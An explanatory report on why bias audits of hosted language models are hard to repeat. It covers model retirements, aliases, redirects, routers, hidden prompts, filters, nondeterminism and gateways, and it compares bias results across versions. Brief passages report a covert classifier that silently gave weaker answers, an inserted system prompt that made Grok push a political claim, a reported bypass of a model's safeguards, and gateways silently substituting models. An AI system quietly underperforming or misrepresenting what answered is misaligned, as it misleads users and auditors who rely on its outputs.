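# Bias audits of proprietary language models that change between versions: reproducibility and transparency

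## What is a bias audit of a language model, and what does repeating one require?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to answer or continue the text a user gives it. A bias audit is a systematic test of whether such a model's outputs differ by group or viewpoint when they should not. An auditor might check whether a model rates the same job application lower when the applicant's name is changed. Academic researchers run many of these audits, and some laws require them. New York City, for example, has required employers since July 2023 to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring (Facchini 2026, *Auditing a Moving Target*). An audit produces information, which other people must then understand and use if anyone is to be held to account (Diakopoulos 2026, *Auditing AI Behavior*). They will want to know whether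 the information is right, and the usual way to check a measurement is to repeat it.

That is often impossible with language models. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) had models rate applications for teaching jobs in a large American school district, and found that the models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. The article's *Supplemental Material* lists eleven models by exact version, as of 27 July 2024. Nine were commercial products that outsiders could reach only over the internet. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives shutdown dates of 26 March 2026 for the GPT-4 version on the list and 23 October 2026 for the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o versions. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page dates the retirement of the five Claude models from the company's own service to between November 2024 and April 2026. The researchers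 had reached Claude through Amazon Bedrock, which hosts other companies' models and sets its own retirement dates, so some versions lasted longer there. AWS's *Model lifecycle* page scheduled the end of Claude 3 Sonnet in two US regions for 30 July 2026, and AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* page gives 27 November as the model's last date, in a Canadian region. By early December 2026, only one of the nine commercial models, GPT-4o mini, had not reached its shutdown date, which OpenAI has set for 14 January 2027.

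A reader who doubts the 2025 finding can therefore study the prompts and try them on a newer model, but cannot run them on most of the models that gave the published answers. Facchini found a similar problem within a single year. Of four models audited in September 2025, two were no longer available by the following September, a third could not be reached by the route the audit had used, and the fourth was still available under the same name but showed a different pattern of bias. Facchini concludes that an audit result is a claim, as of a particular date, about something the provider controls.

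### What an auditor can reach

An auditor usually queries a commercial model through its API, the programming interface through which software sends requests to a hosted model. A request contains an identifier (the name of the model), the prompt (the text to answer) and often a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the prompt. It may also contain settings, of which temperature matters most here. The model builds its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score z for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

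p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here T is the temperature and the sum runs over all tokens. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Raising T spreads the probability more evenly across tokens, so the software draws the most likely token less often.

The same request can thus get different answers from an unchanged model. In early trials at the default temperature, Gaebler and colleagues saw ratings of the same applicant vary by around 0.5 points on a scale of 1 to 5. Setting the temperature to 0, which in principle makes the model always pick the most likely token, reduces this noise but does not fully remove it. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, warn that temperature 0 does not make a model deterministic, and two of the services they queried added random sampling that they could not switch off. Providers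 may also remove the setting. The version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 returns an error for any request that specifies a temperature, so an auditor using it must change any older request that set one before resending it.

How much else an outsider can control depends on how open the model is. A closed model is available only through its provider's chat product or API, and its weights, the numbers learned in training, stay secret. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, stress that people using a closed model may be interacting with more than a language model, because the provider can add a hidden system prompt, filters and other components. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. To call a model open-weight, Michaelov and colleagues also require access to the tokenizer (the component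 that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code, so outsiders can examine what it learned from.

Two of the eleven models in the hiring audit, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, have open weights. The researchers still queried them through Bedrock, where AWS will stop serving both on 30 March 2027. Anyone who has stored the weights can keep running the models after that date.

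### The correspondence audit

The simplest measure of bias in hiring compares selection rates. If a model recommends 40% of the women who apply and 50% of the men, the adverse impact ratio is 40/50, or 0.8. Under the "four-fifths" rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a ratio of 0.8 or lower is a warning sign. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, the 2024 version of their study, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues began with this ratio and explained why it was inconclusive. The women in the pool might have been better or worse qualified than the men, so unequal rates need not come from bias in the model.

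Social scientists had faced the same difficulty with human employers and developed the correspondence test, in which the researcher writes matched applications that differ only in a signal of group membership. The encyclopedia entry *Correspondence Tests* credits the method to Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke, who in 1969 tested employers in England with applicants named John Robinson, Errol Gardiner or Santokh Singh. Researchers regularly swap the letters between the candidates so that a better-written letter cannot favour one group.

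*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) reports the best-known American experiment. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered over 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés, usually sending two stronger and two weaker ones to each. One of each kind, picked at random, carried a distinctively African-American name. Applicants with White-sounding names had to send about 10 résumés for each callback, and applicants with African-American-sounding names about 15. Because chance decided which résumé got which name, the names must have caused the gap. It is less clear what employers inferred from the names, which may suggest social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relationship between a first name's callback rate and the education of mothers who had chosen it.

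Gaebler and colleagues applied the design to language models. They obtained 1,373 real applications through a public records request and kept the 801 that had both a résumé and a recorded interview, which they transcribed. From each they made eight synthetic applications, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by replacing the name, pronouns and other clues. The names came from North Carolina's voter file, twenty for each combination. Because the college might also hint at race, they replaced it with one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random. To check that the models could detect the intended race and gender, they asked them to state both for each applicant. In most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

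In the audit itself, the researchers gave each model a job description and one application. They asked it to summarise the candidate's strengths and weaknesses and to give ratings from 1 to 5, the last of them for whether to hire. They then compared average hiring ratings between groups. According to the supplement, the differences correspond to a few percentage points in hiring rates and are largest when an employer hires only the top-rated candidates. The researchers repeated the test on GPT-3.5 with four rewordings of the prompt and with the name of a mostly White district in West Virginia in place of the Texan district, and the estimates changed only modestly.

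The design detects only the effect of the clues that the auditor changes. A model that ignored names would pass even if it marked down applicants whose race it could infer from their work history or way of speaking. Gaebler and colleagues showed that such inference remains possible after names and pronouns are removed.

### The gap and its standard error

An invented example shows how an auditor turns such answers into a number. The auditor sends 1,000 applications to a model twice, once with a name that signals group A and once with a name that signals group B, and asks each time whether to invite the applicant. In 430 pairs the model invites both versions and in 470 neither. In 60 pairs it invites only the A version, and in 40 only the B version. Write n for the number of pairs, b for the pairs that favour only A and c for those that favour only B. Then

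gap = (b − c)/n = (60 − 40)/1,000 = 0.020, or 2.0 percentage points.

The standard error is the typical distance between a gap measured this way and the gap that an unlimited number of such pairs would give. To find it, score each pair +1 if it favours A, −1 if it favours B and 0 otherwise. The gap is the average score, and the usual formula for the error of an average becomes

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(100 − 0.4) / 1,000 ≈ 0.010, or about 1.0 point.

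A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from just above 0 to just under 4 points. The auditor has some evidence that the model favours group A, but only a rough idea of how much.

Pairing considerably reduces the standard error here. If the auditor had sent the A names and the B names with two unrelated sets of 1,000 applications and found the same invitation rates, 49% and 47%, the standard error would have been about 2.2 points, too large to distinguish the 2-point gap from chance. The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 1,000 pairs came from only 50 résumés, the true uncertainty could be much larger, which is why Gaebler and colleagues grouped all the synthetic applications made from one real applicant when they computed their standard errors. The standard error also doesn't account for any change in the model after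 the test, so comparing audits from two dates takes further steps.

### The model under test and the model that scores

A proprietary model can have two roles in an audit. The audited model is the one whose bias the auditor wants to measure, and a scoring model labels or grades what the audited model wrote. GPT-4o mini had both roles in the hiring study. Gaebler and colleagues audited it along with ten other models, and they also used it to convert the other models' replies into a uniform format so that a program could read the ratings. They checked 100 conversions by hand and found no errors.

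Even a task as simple as extracting a rating can affect the result. GPT-4o mini could not extract a valid rating from about a quarter of Mixtral 8x7B's replies, and this happened 6.3 percentage points more often for Asian than for White applicants. A different scoring model might have extracted ratings from some of those replies and so changed which applications counted. The 2024 version of the study also used a different model, GPT-3.5, to read the models' answers about race and gender, while the later version used GPT-4o mini. An audit of an open-weight model can therefore still depend on when a company retires the model that does the scoring.

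### Three ways to repeat an audit

The easiest way to repeat an audit is to rerun the analysis on saved outputs. This requires nothing from the provider if the original auditors published the raw answers, prompts, code and any scores that a second model assigned. It can also expose mistakes. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, ratings for Black names at first seemed to drop by 0.32 points relative to White names. But the two groups of names had appeared on different applications, and the difference shrank to 0.01 once the comparison accounted for this. Vohra and Ravikiran have released their raw responses, so anyone can redo this correction even after all five of their models are no longer available.

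Querying the same model again requires far more than reanalysis does. The identifier must still lead to the same model, the API must still accept the original settings, and the hidden system prompt and filters must not have changed. Michaelov and colleagues say a provider would have to offer a choice of exact version, lasting access to old versions, and some assurance that it will keep both promises. They knew of no provider that offered all this. Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access to it for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights of its models and hopes to make past ones available again at some point. To query an open-weight model again, an auditor needs a stored copy, suitable hardware and a record of the software, but no provider. Reanalysis and renewed querying both test reproducibility, which means getting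 the same result by rerunning the original materials and procedure. Renewed querying can reproduce a result only to within run-to-run noise.

Replicability means reaching the same conclusion with newly collected data, perhaps from other models, so the provider need only offer some model to test. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models current in 2026. The requests contained job applications, loan applications and medical triage cases that differed only in the person's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the models rated Black names 0.047 points higher than White names, the same direction that Gaebler and colleagues had reported, but the difference was too small to be significant after correction.

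The two studies are hard to interpret together. The newer models may be less biased, the short synthetic profiles used in 2026 may bring out less bias than real résumés with interview transcripts, or the earlier effect may have been specific to teaching jobs. Vohra and Ravikiran describe the same problem in the wider literature. Some audits find favouritism towards women and minorities and others find penalties, but the studies also differ in their models, applications, signals and measures. The direct way to separate these explanations is to test both generations of models on the same applications. Anyone with the weights can still do this for the two Mistral models of 2024, but the announced shutdown dates have passed for eight of the nine closed models.

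## What can change behind a model's name?

When a provider shuts a model down, an auditor who queries it gets an error message and knows that the audit cannot be rerun. Changes to a model that still answers are harder to notice. Facchini sorts them by whether the identifier still refers to the same model. In version drift it does, but the provider changes how it serves the model, for example by adding a filter. In product drift the provider replaces the model, redirects its requests to another one or retires it. The answers alone don't show which kind of drift has occurred. Facchini could not tell which kind caused the changed results from GPT-4.1, the only model in the audit that was still available under its 2025 name.

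Suppose an auditor sends a job application to a hosted model and asks for a rating. The table lists the points along the request's path where the provider can alter the result.

| Point on the path | What the provider can change | Kind of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Alias | The model that a general name, such as one ending in "latest", leads to | Product drift |
| Redirect | The model that answers requests for an older one | Product drift |
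| Router | The choice among several models for each request | Product drift, for any request that now reaches another model |
| Hidden system prompt | The provider's own instructions to the model | Version drift |
| Input and output filters | The requests and answers that get through | Version drift |
| Default reasoning effort | How much the model works through before answering, if the user doesn't specify it | Version drift |
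| Decoding settings | The way the software picks each token from the model's probabilities | Version drift |
| Precision and hardware | The rounding of numbers and the machines that do the arithmetic | Version drift |

### Aliases and redirects

An alias is designed to be switched from one model to another. Google's changelog for its Gemini API (2026) shows that the alias gemini-flash-latest switched to Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. The default reasoning effort fell from high to medium between those two models, so a script that used the alias and left the effort unset got a new model and a lower reasoning effort at the same time. Four of the six companies whose documents Facchini examined offer aliases, and Mistral warns that changes may affect alias users without notice.

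Even a dated identifier can be redirected to a different model. Google released gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 as a public preview on 4 April 2025. It redirected the name to a newer preview on 6 May and, by 26 June, to the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google has done the same with a finished model, which users might expect to be more stable than a preview. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and its documentation page for the model, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), listed the identifier gemini-3.7-flash as "Stable". Eight weeks later, on 8 October, Google began routing all requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash. It redirected Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash on the same day. Gemini 3.8 Flash is clearly a different model from Gemini 3.7 Flash. In Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash*, it scores 90.8% on Terminal-bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, against 81.6% for its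 predecessor. The two are almost level on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

This redirect happened during Facchini's study. Facchini had tested Gemini 3.7 Flash on 14 September and was due to repeat the test five weeks later. Rerunning the old script would have produced no error, but it would have recorded Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers under the name Gemini 3.7 Flash. Facchini instead requested the new model by name and kept the two sets of results separate. Google had announced the change in its changelog, but, according to Facchini, nothing in the model's response disclosed it.

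### Routers

A router is software that chooses a model for each request. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and the user's explicit wishes. The name GPT-5 covered at least five variants, which Fortune (2025) listed from the technical documentation: a main model and a reasoning model, a "mini" version of each, and a "pro" version of the reasoning model.

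OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* reports that the company kept training the router on live signals, such as when users switched models and which responses they preferred. The same question could therefore reach a different model a month later, without any new release. The card also reports that mini versions took over once a user hit a usage limit. An auditor who pasted hundreds of applications into one ChatGPT account might have had the later ones rated by a smaller model. If all the applications with White names came first, a difference between the two models could look like racial bias. Sending the applications in random order would prevent that mistake, though the ratings would still come from a mixture of models.

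In *The invisible orchestrator*, Sampaio (2025) argues that "GPT-5" does not adequately describe a research method, because the researcher cannot report which model produced the output. That seems right for ChatGPT's automatic mode. But Sampaio goes too far in concluding that replication has become impossible in principle. The router is part of ChatGPT, and a researcher who uses the API can request a particular model, even if other parts of the service remain hidden.

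Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that on 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default. An audit of free ChatGPT from that autumn therefore describes routing that ended within months.

### Instructions, filters and defaults

Even if a request reaches the same model as before, the provider may have changed the system prompt sent with it. Michaelov and colleagues believe that the overwhelming majority of closed models with a chat interface have a hidden, undocumented system prompt. Anthropic is one of the few companies that publish any part of theirs. Small differences in wording can change a model's answers considerably, so an edit to the system prompt can alter an audit result even when the weights stay the same.

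The clearest political example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On 14 May 2025, Grok began to answer unrelated posts on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, which had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts from then on. An audit of Grok's political views that day would have measured the effect of the inserted instruction. People noticed this change because the results were absurd, but a subtler one could have gone unreported.

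Filters are separate programs that check requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user. Some are directly relevant to audits of political viewpoints. For instance, Google added a "civic integrity" filter, which concerns elections, to the Gemini API on 24 September 2024.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had three different filter arrangements within its first month. At its launch on 9 June 2026, a classifier (a smaller AI system that sorts requests) flagged some queries, and the service gave weaker answers to them without telling anyone. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". According to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), by 11 June Anthropic was openly sending flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the API returned a machine-readable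 reason. This is a great improvement for audits, because under the original arrangement an auditor could not have separated Fable 5's normal answers from the deliberately weakened ones.

The third arrangement followed a suspension. After Amazon researchers found a way around the model's safeguards, the US government placed export controls on it on 12 June, and Anthropic withdrew it for all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced its return on 1 July with a newly trained classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding. Facchini records the weights as unchanged and counts the redeployment as version drift. But Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests, so that part of the data describes a different model.

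The new classifier screens for cybersecurity misuse, so most hiring audits would probably never trigger it. An audit that used programmers' applications with code samples might trigger it. The auditor would then have to record each notice of a blocked request and analyse those answers separately.

Defaults are the values used for settings that a request leaves out. These settings include reasoning effort and decoding settings such as temperature, top-k and top-p. Top-k limits the choice of next token to the k most likely, and top-p limits it to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* lists that model's defaults as temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 and top-k 64.

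Specifying the values in each request protects an auditor only while the provider applies them. In November 2024 Google moved the alias gemini-1.5-flash to a version that reduced any top-k above 40 to 40. On 21 July 2026 Google deprecated all three settings, which means it now advises against using them and may remove them. Auditors who rely on temperature 0 may soon be unable to set it.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

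Output still varies somewhat between runs at temperature 0. Michaelov and colleagues note that closed models do not offer fully deterministic output, even where the API gives some control over decoding.

A computer rounds numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which it adds them can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would round 1,000 + 8 to 1,010.

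A language model computes each token's score from a huge number of such sums. The real rounding errors are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. If "yes" has a score of 12.3401 and "no" has 12.3400, a shift of 0.0002 can reverse the choice. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of a long answer may be quite different.

The order of addition can vary even when the request and the model are the same, mainly because of batching. A server processes requests from many users together to make better use of the hardware, and the software may split up its sums differently for a large batch than for a small one. An auditor can't see or control the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

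Many large models also use a design called mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, or "experts". When two experts score almost equally for a token, a rounding difference can change which one processes it. In some versions of the design, each expert can also process only a limited number of tokens per batch, and other users' text can take up the available places.

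In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, tested how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary. They sent an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, a request to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City.

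He and colleagues next rewrote parts of the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The model they tested, Qwen3-235B, is a mixture-of-experts model, so choosing among experts does not by itself rule out repeatable answers. In a separate test on a smaller model, an improved version of the new software took about 60% longer than the standard software. Providers could offer this as an option, but users of an ordinary API cannot turn it on themselves.

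For a rating or a yes-or-no decision, these effects should mostly matter in borderline cases. They add run-to-run noise, but nothing in the mechanism singles out one group of applicants. A lasting change, such as moving the model to new hardware or storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory (quantization), can shift the scores for every later request. Michaelov and colleagues note that providers rarely, if ever, disclose such details.

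Facchini did find a general acknowledgement in OpenAI's documentation that the company changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, and that this can change the same model's output. OpenAI gives no dates for these changes. Anthropic promises that its snapshots stay fixed, but excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings from the promise. An auditor can therefore often look up when product drift happened, but usually has no date for version drift to compare with a change in the results.

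### The API and the chat product

Researchers like APIs because they can use them to send thousands of uniform requests. Each of Facchini's requests, for example, was a single message with no system prompt and no memory of earlier requests. This setup is closer to an automated screening system than to a recruiter pasting résumés into ChatGPT. ChatGPT may add its own system prompt, web search and information from the user's earlier conversations, and it may use a different model.

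The model a person uses in ChatGPT depends on their plan. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), OpenAI introduced GPT-6 in ChatGPT on 7 October 2026, giving Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users GPT-6 Sol and Free and Go users GPT-6 Luna. The models in Work and Codex, two other parts of the same product, did not change. "We tested ChatGPT in October 2026" could therefore refer to several models, even if every test took place on one day.

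The default model also changes often, and some of these changes affect how ChatGPT handles sensitive questions. TechInformed reported that GPT-5.3 Instant, an earlier default, was meant to make fewer unnecessary refusals and moralise less before answering. If an older model declined a question about immigration and a newer one answers it, an audit of political viewpoints gains an answer, and its average may move even though no stated opinion has changed. OpenAI left GPT-5.3 Instant off by default on its Enterprise and Edu plans, so a student could have had different default models on a university account and a personal one.

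In May 2026 OpenAI replaced that default with GPT-5.5 Instant. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that stronger personalisation came first to Plus and Pro subscribers on the web. Two auditors with different chat histories may therefore get different answers from the same model. Testing with new accounts avoids this difference but leaves out the personalisation that real users experience.

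The results of an API audit may not apply to a hiring tool built on the same API, because the tool's maker adds its own instructions and filters. To find out how the tool treats applicants, an auditor has to test the tool itself.

Access to a model through an API can depend on the account. Since 18 September 2026, Google has limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before. An independent researcher who has never used one of these models therefore cannot rerun an audit of it, though the team that ran the audit may still be able to.

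### Hosts and gateways

Many users reach a model through another company. A host, such as Amazon Bedrock, runs the model on its own machines, while a gateway passes requests on to several providers. Either can change the answers in ways that the provider's changelog may not cover. The host of an open-weight model also chooses the numerical precision and the software, so two hosts can return different answers from the same published weights.

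The format of a request can affect whether an auditor learns that a model does not support a setting. APIYI (2026), a reseller of access to models, tested a "minimal" reasoning setting that Gemini 3.8 Flash does not support. Requests in Google's format produced an error. Requests in the format that OpenAI made popular went through, but the service ignored the setting and charged for the reasoning as usual. An auditor using the second format would have reported minimal reasoning when the model had used a different level.

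Some gateways do worse than ignore a setting. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested whether ten commercial gateways gave customers the model they had asked for. They put questions on mathematics, science, recent events and geography to the official services and recorded features of the answers, such as correctness, length and number of reasoning steps. They then trained a classifier for each model to recognise its typical pattern, and compared the gateways' answers with that pattern. They also held 25-turn conversations in which they told the model a preference, later changed it, and finally asked what it was.

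Lin and colleagues found silent model substitutions, poorer memory of earlier turns and departures from advertised prices among the ten gateways. Their method detects differences in behaviour but cannot show what happens inside a gateway, so it could be wrong about any single case. Still, a gateway has an obvious financial motive to substitute a cheaper model.

Gateways can also shorten a long prompt without notifying the user. If a gateway cut off the end of a long application, the model would rate the candidate without receiving their last jobs or interview answers. If it cut off the part with the name, an audit of racial bias would find no difference between groups, because the model would have received identical applications.

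## How much do measured biases change from one version to the next?

A provider can make large changes to a model under the same name without altering its biases, so auditors have to repeat the same test to find out whether a bias has changed, but they seldom do. Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* that the literature still relies heavily on one-off tests of single versions. The most detailed exception is the audit that Facchini ran three times in 13 months.

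### The same investment pitch, three times

Facchini asked models to act as a venture capitalist, decide whether to fund a start-up and, if so, name an amount in euros. The pitch was always for an AI language-learning tool, and only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. Thirty-six names signalled the founder's gender and one of six origins: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma. The university was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a lower-ranked one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology).

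These details combine into 216 founders. Each model judged every founder 25 times, or 5,400 calls per pitch. Facchini ran the test on 14 September 2025, 14 September 2026, and 18 and 19 October 2026, making 248,400 calls in all.

The main result is that models gave more money to founders from elite universities. Facchini does not call this preference unfair, since investors may have economic reasons to value an elite degree and the law does not protect people without one. The preference is useful for comparing versions because it is large and appears in every model, so changes in it should be easier to see than changes in a tiny gap between names.

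To compare models that offer very different sums, Facchini used Cohen's d:

d = (average for elite founders − average for other founders) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the amounts vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

### One snapshot, a year apart

Facchini sent character-for-character identical prompts in both years to GPT-4.1, the one model still available under its 2025 name. The table gives d for six of the nine effects Facchini measured. A positive d means more money for the group named first.

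| Effect in GPT-4.1 | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite rather than other university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| French rather than White American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Roma rather than White American name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Female rather than male founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Chinese rather than American university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
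| British rather than American university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The elite preference fell from €16,950 to €12,966 per founder, and the preference for French names disappeared. A joint test of all nine effects gave p = 0.005, so differences at least this large would arise about once in 200 times if nothing had changed.

The audit gives good evidence that the overall pattern of effects changed, but only weak evidence about which effects changed. If every call counts as a separate observation, four of the changes are significant: those for elite universities, French names, Chinese universities and British universities. But the calls used only 36 names, six of them French. A model might treat "Jeanne Bernard" differently from other French names, and thousands more calls with the same six names would not reveal that. Facchini therefore ran a stricter test that counts each name, rather than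 each call, as one observation, and then applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when a researcher tests several effects at once. No individual change was significant under this test, with a p-value of 0.131 for French names and 0.585 for elite universities.

The October repeat supports the view that the change was real. None of the nine effects changed detectably in those five weeks, whereas over the year the elite effect had changed ten times as much and the French effect four times as much. For female, Latinx and Kurdish founders, however, the change over the year was less than twice the five-week change, so it may be ordinary variation.

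Facchini also broke the elite effect down by country. Harvard's advantage over Utah fell from €29,269 to €17,629. Oxford's advantage over Sussex (about €17,000) and Tsinghua's over Harbin (under €5,000) hardly changed. This breakdown was exploratory, but if it holds, an auditor who used only British universities would have concluded that GPT-4.1 was stable.

In 2025, Facchini's program did not save the model name that the API returned with each answer. Its code shows that it requested GPT-4.1, but nothing from OpenAI confirms which model replied.

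### When a successor takes over

Facchini also compared four models with those their providers offered a year later. Models favoured elite founders and female founders in all sixteen runs of the language-tool pitch, which covered ten models from five providers. Replacing a model did not remove either preference, but it often changed the preference's size.

| Older and newer model | Elite effect (d) | Elite gap in euros |
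|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 → 0.34 | 12,966 → 24,987 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.42 → 0.41 | 32,141 → 21,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.24 → 0.77 | 31,421 → 75,055 |
| Mistral Large 2411 and Mistral Large 2512 | 0.23 → 0.51 | 24,084 → 19,691 |

The two measures often give different results. For Mistral, d more than doubled while the gap in euros fell. The newer model's offers varied much less (the standard deviation dropped from €106,000 to €39,000), so a smaller gap produced a larger d. For OpenAI, the gap in euros nearly doubled while d fell slightly. A researcher comparing models might prefer d, but a founder would care about the gap in euros, and a re-audit that reported only d would have missed most of what changed at OpenAI and Google.

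DeepSeek's bias also changed form. The older model funded elite founders about 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave funded elite founders €30,435 more than other funded founders. In the newer model, the gap in funding rates grew to about 33 points, while the gap in amounts shrank to €9,403. The newer model funded about 91% of elite founders, up from about 62%, while the rate for other founders stayed close to 56%. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported that the gap had fallen by two thirds.

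Facchini tested the two OpenAI models on the same day. The tests in the other comparisons were a year apart, so a change in how the provider served its models could have contributed to the differences. All four successors differed from their predecessors in the overall pattern of effects, but after correction for the 36 separate tests, only DeepSeek's showed a clear change in the elite preference.

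Measured bias can change within weeks. Between September and October 2026, d for Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and the elite gap, initially €36,709, grew by about €34,000. This change passed the strict test, so Claude's measured bias changed more in five weeks than GPT-4.1's had in a year. GPT-5.6 Sol's effect halved, from 0.34 to 0.17, but that change did not pass the test, and the effect had already varied between 0.27 and 0.42 within the September run. Because Facchini retested each model only once, it is unclear whether Claude's change was lasting or a normal fluctuation.

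In a third experiment, Facchini gave six models six different pitches, including delivery software, a physiotherapy app and a marketplace for second-hand children's clothes. The elite preference was significant in 33 of the 36 combinations, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for all three exceptions. The direction of the bias thus depended little on the business. The size depended on it a lot: the largest effect was 1.6 times the smallest for Claude and 2.7 times for Mistral. A new pitch could therefore alter the result about as much as a new version did. (Every model received the pitches in the same order, so some of this variation may reflect the time of the call.)

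### Did hiring bias reverse?

Facchini found that the main preference kept its direction, but Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) concluded in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* that racial bias in hiring had reversed between model generations. They tested 14 models that they say were released between May 2023 and April 2026.

Their test was a correspondence audit with 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States. They invented four pairs of candidates for each advertisement, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. The model saw one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a telephone interview.

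GPT-3.5 Turbo's output was "yes" for only the White candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black candidate in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. For comparison, Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found a gap of 1.6 points.

All 13 later models leaned the other way, by 0.14 to 3.01 points. The gap is significant for seven of them even after correction for testing 14 models, significant only before the correction for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, and not significant for the other four. The gender results are similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models in that test favoured women and two showed no clear gap.

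Every model received the same applications and instructions, so a change in the test cannot explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo differed from the rest. Gao and colleagues suggest that the cause is alignment training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model responds to people. On their account, this training first pushed models past neutrality, then back towards it as the methods matured.

The evidence for a reversal between generations is much weaker than the number of pairs suggests, mainly because GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model from 2023, so nobody can tell whether its bias was typical of its time or peculiar to it. Its approval rate was unusually high. It approved 91% of candidates, or roughly 92% of White candidates and 90% of Black candidates, while no other model in the race test approved more than 78%. This racial gap is similar in percentage points to the one Bertrand and Mullainathan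 found among human employers, but the relative disadvantage is much smaller. In their experiment, White names received about 50% more callbacks than Black names.

Even the date of that one model is uncertain, because Gao and colleagues list names such as "GPT-3.5-turbo" without snapshot dates. OpenAI released several snapshots under that name, and in early 2024 it pointed the undated identifier to one from January 2024. If the study used the undated identifier after that change, its only 2023 model was really a 2024 model. The article also dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released that model in October 2025 and announced Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024. Either the date or the name must be wrong, and a dated identifier would have shown which.

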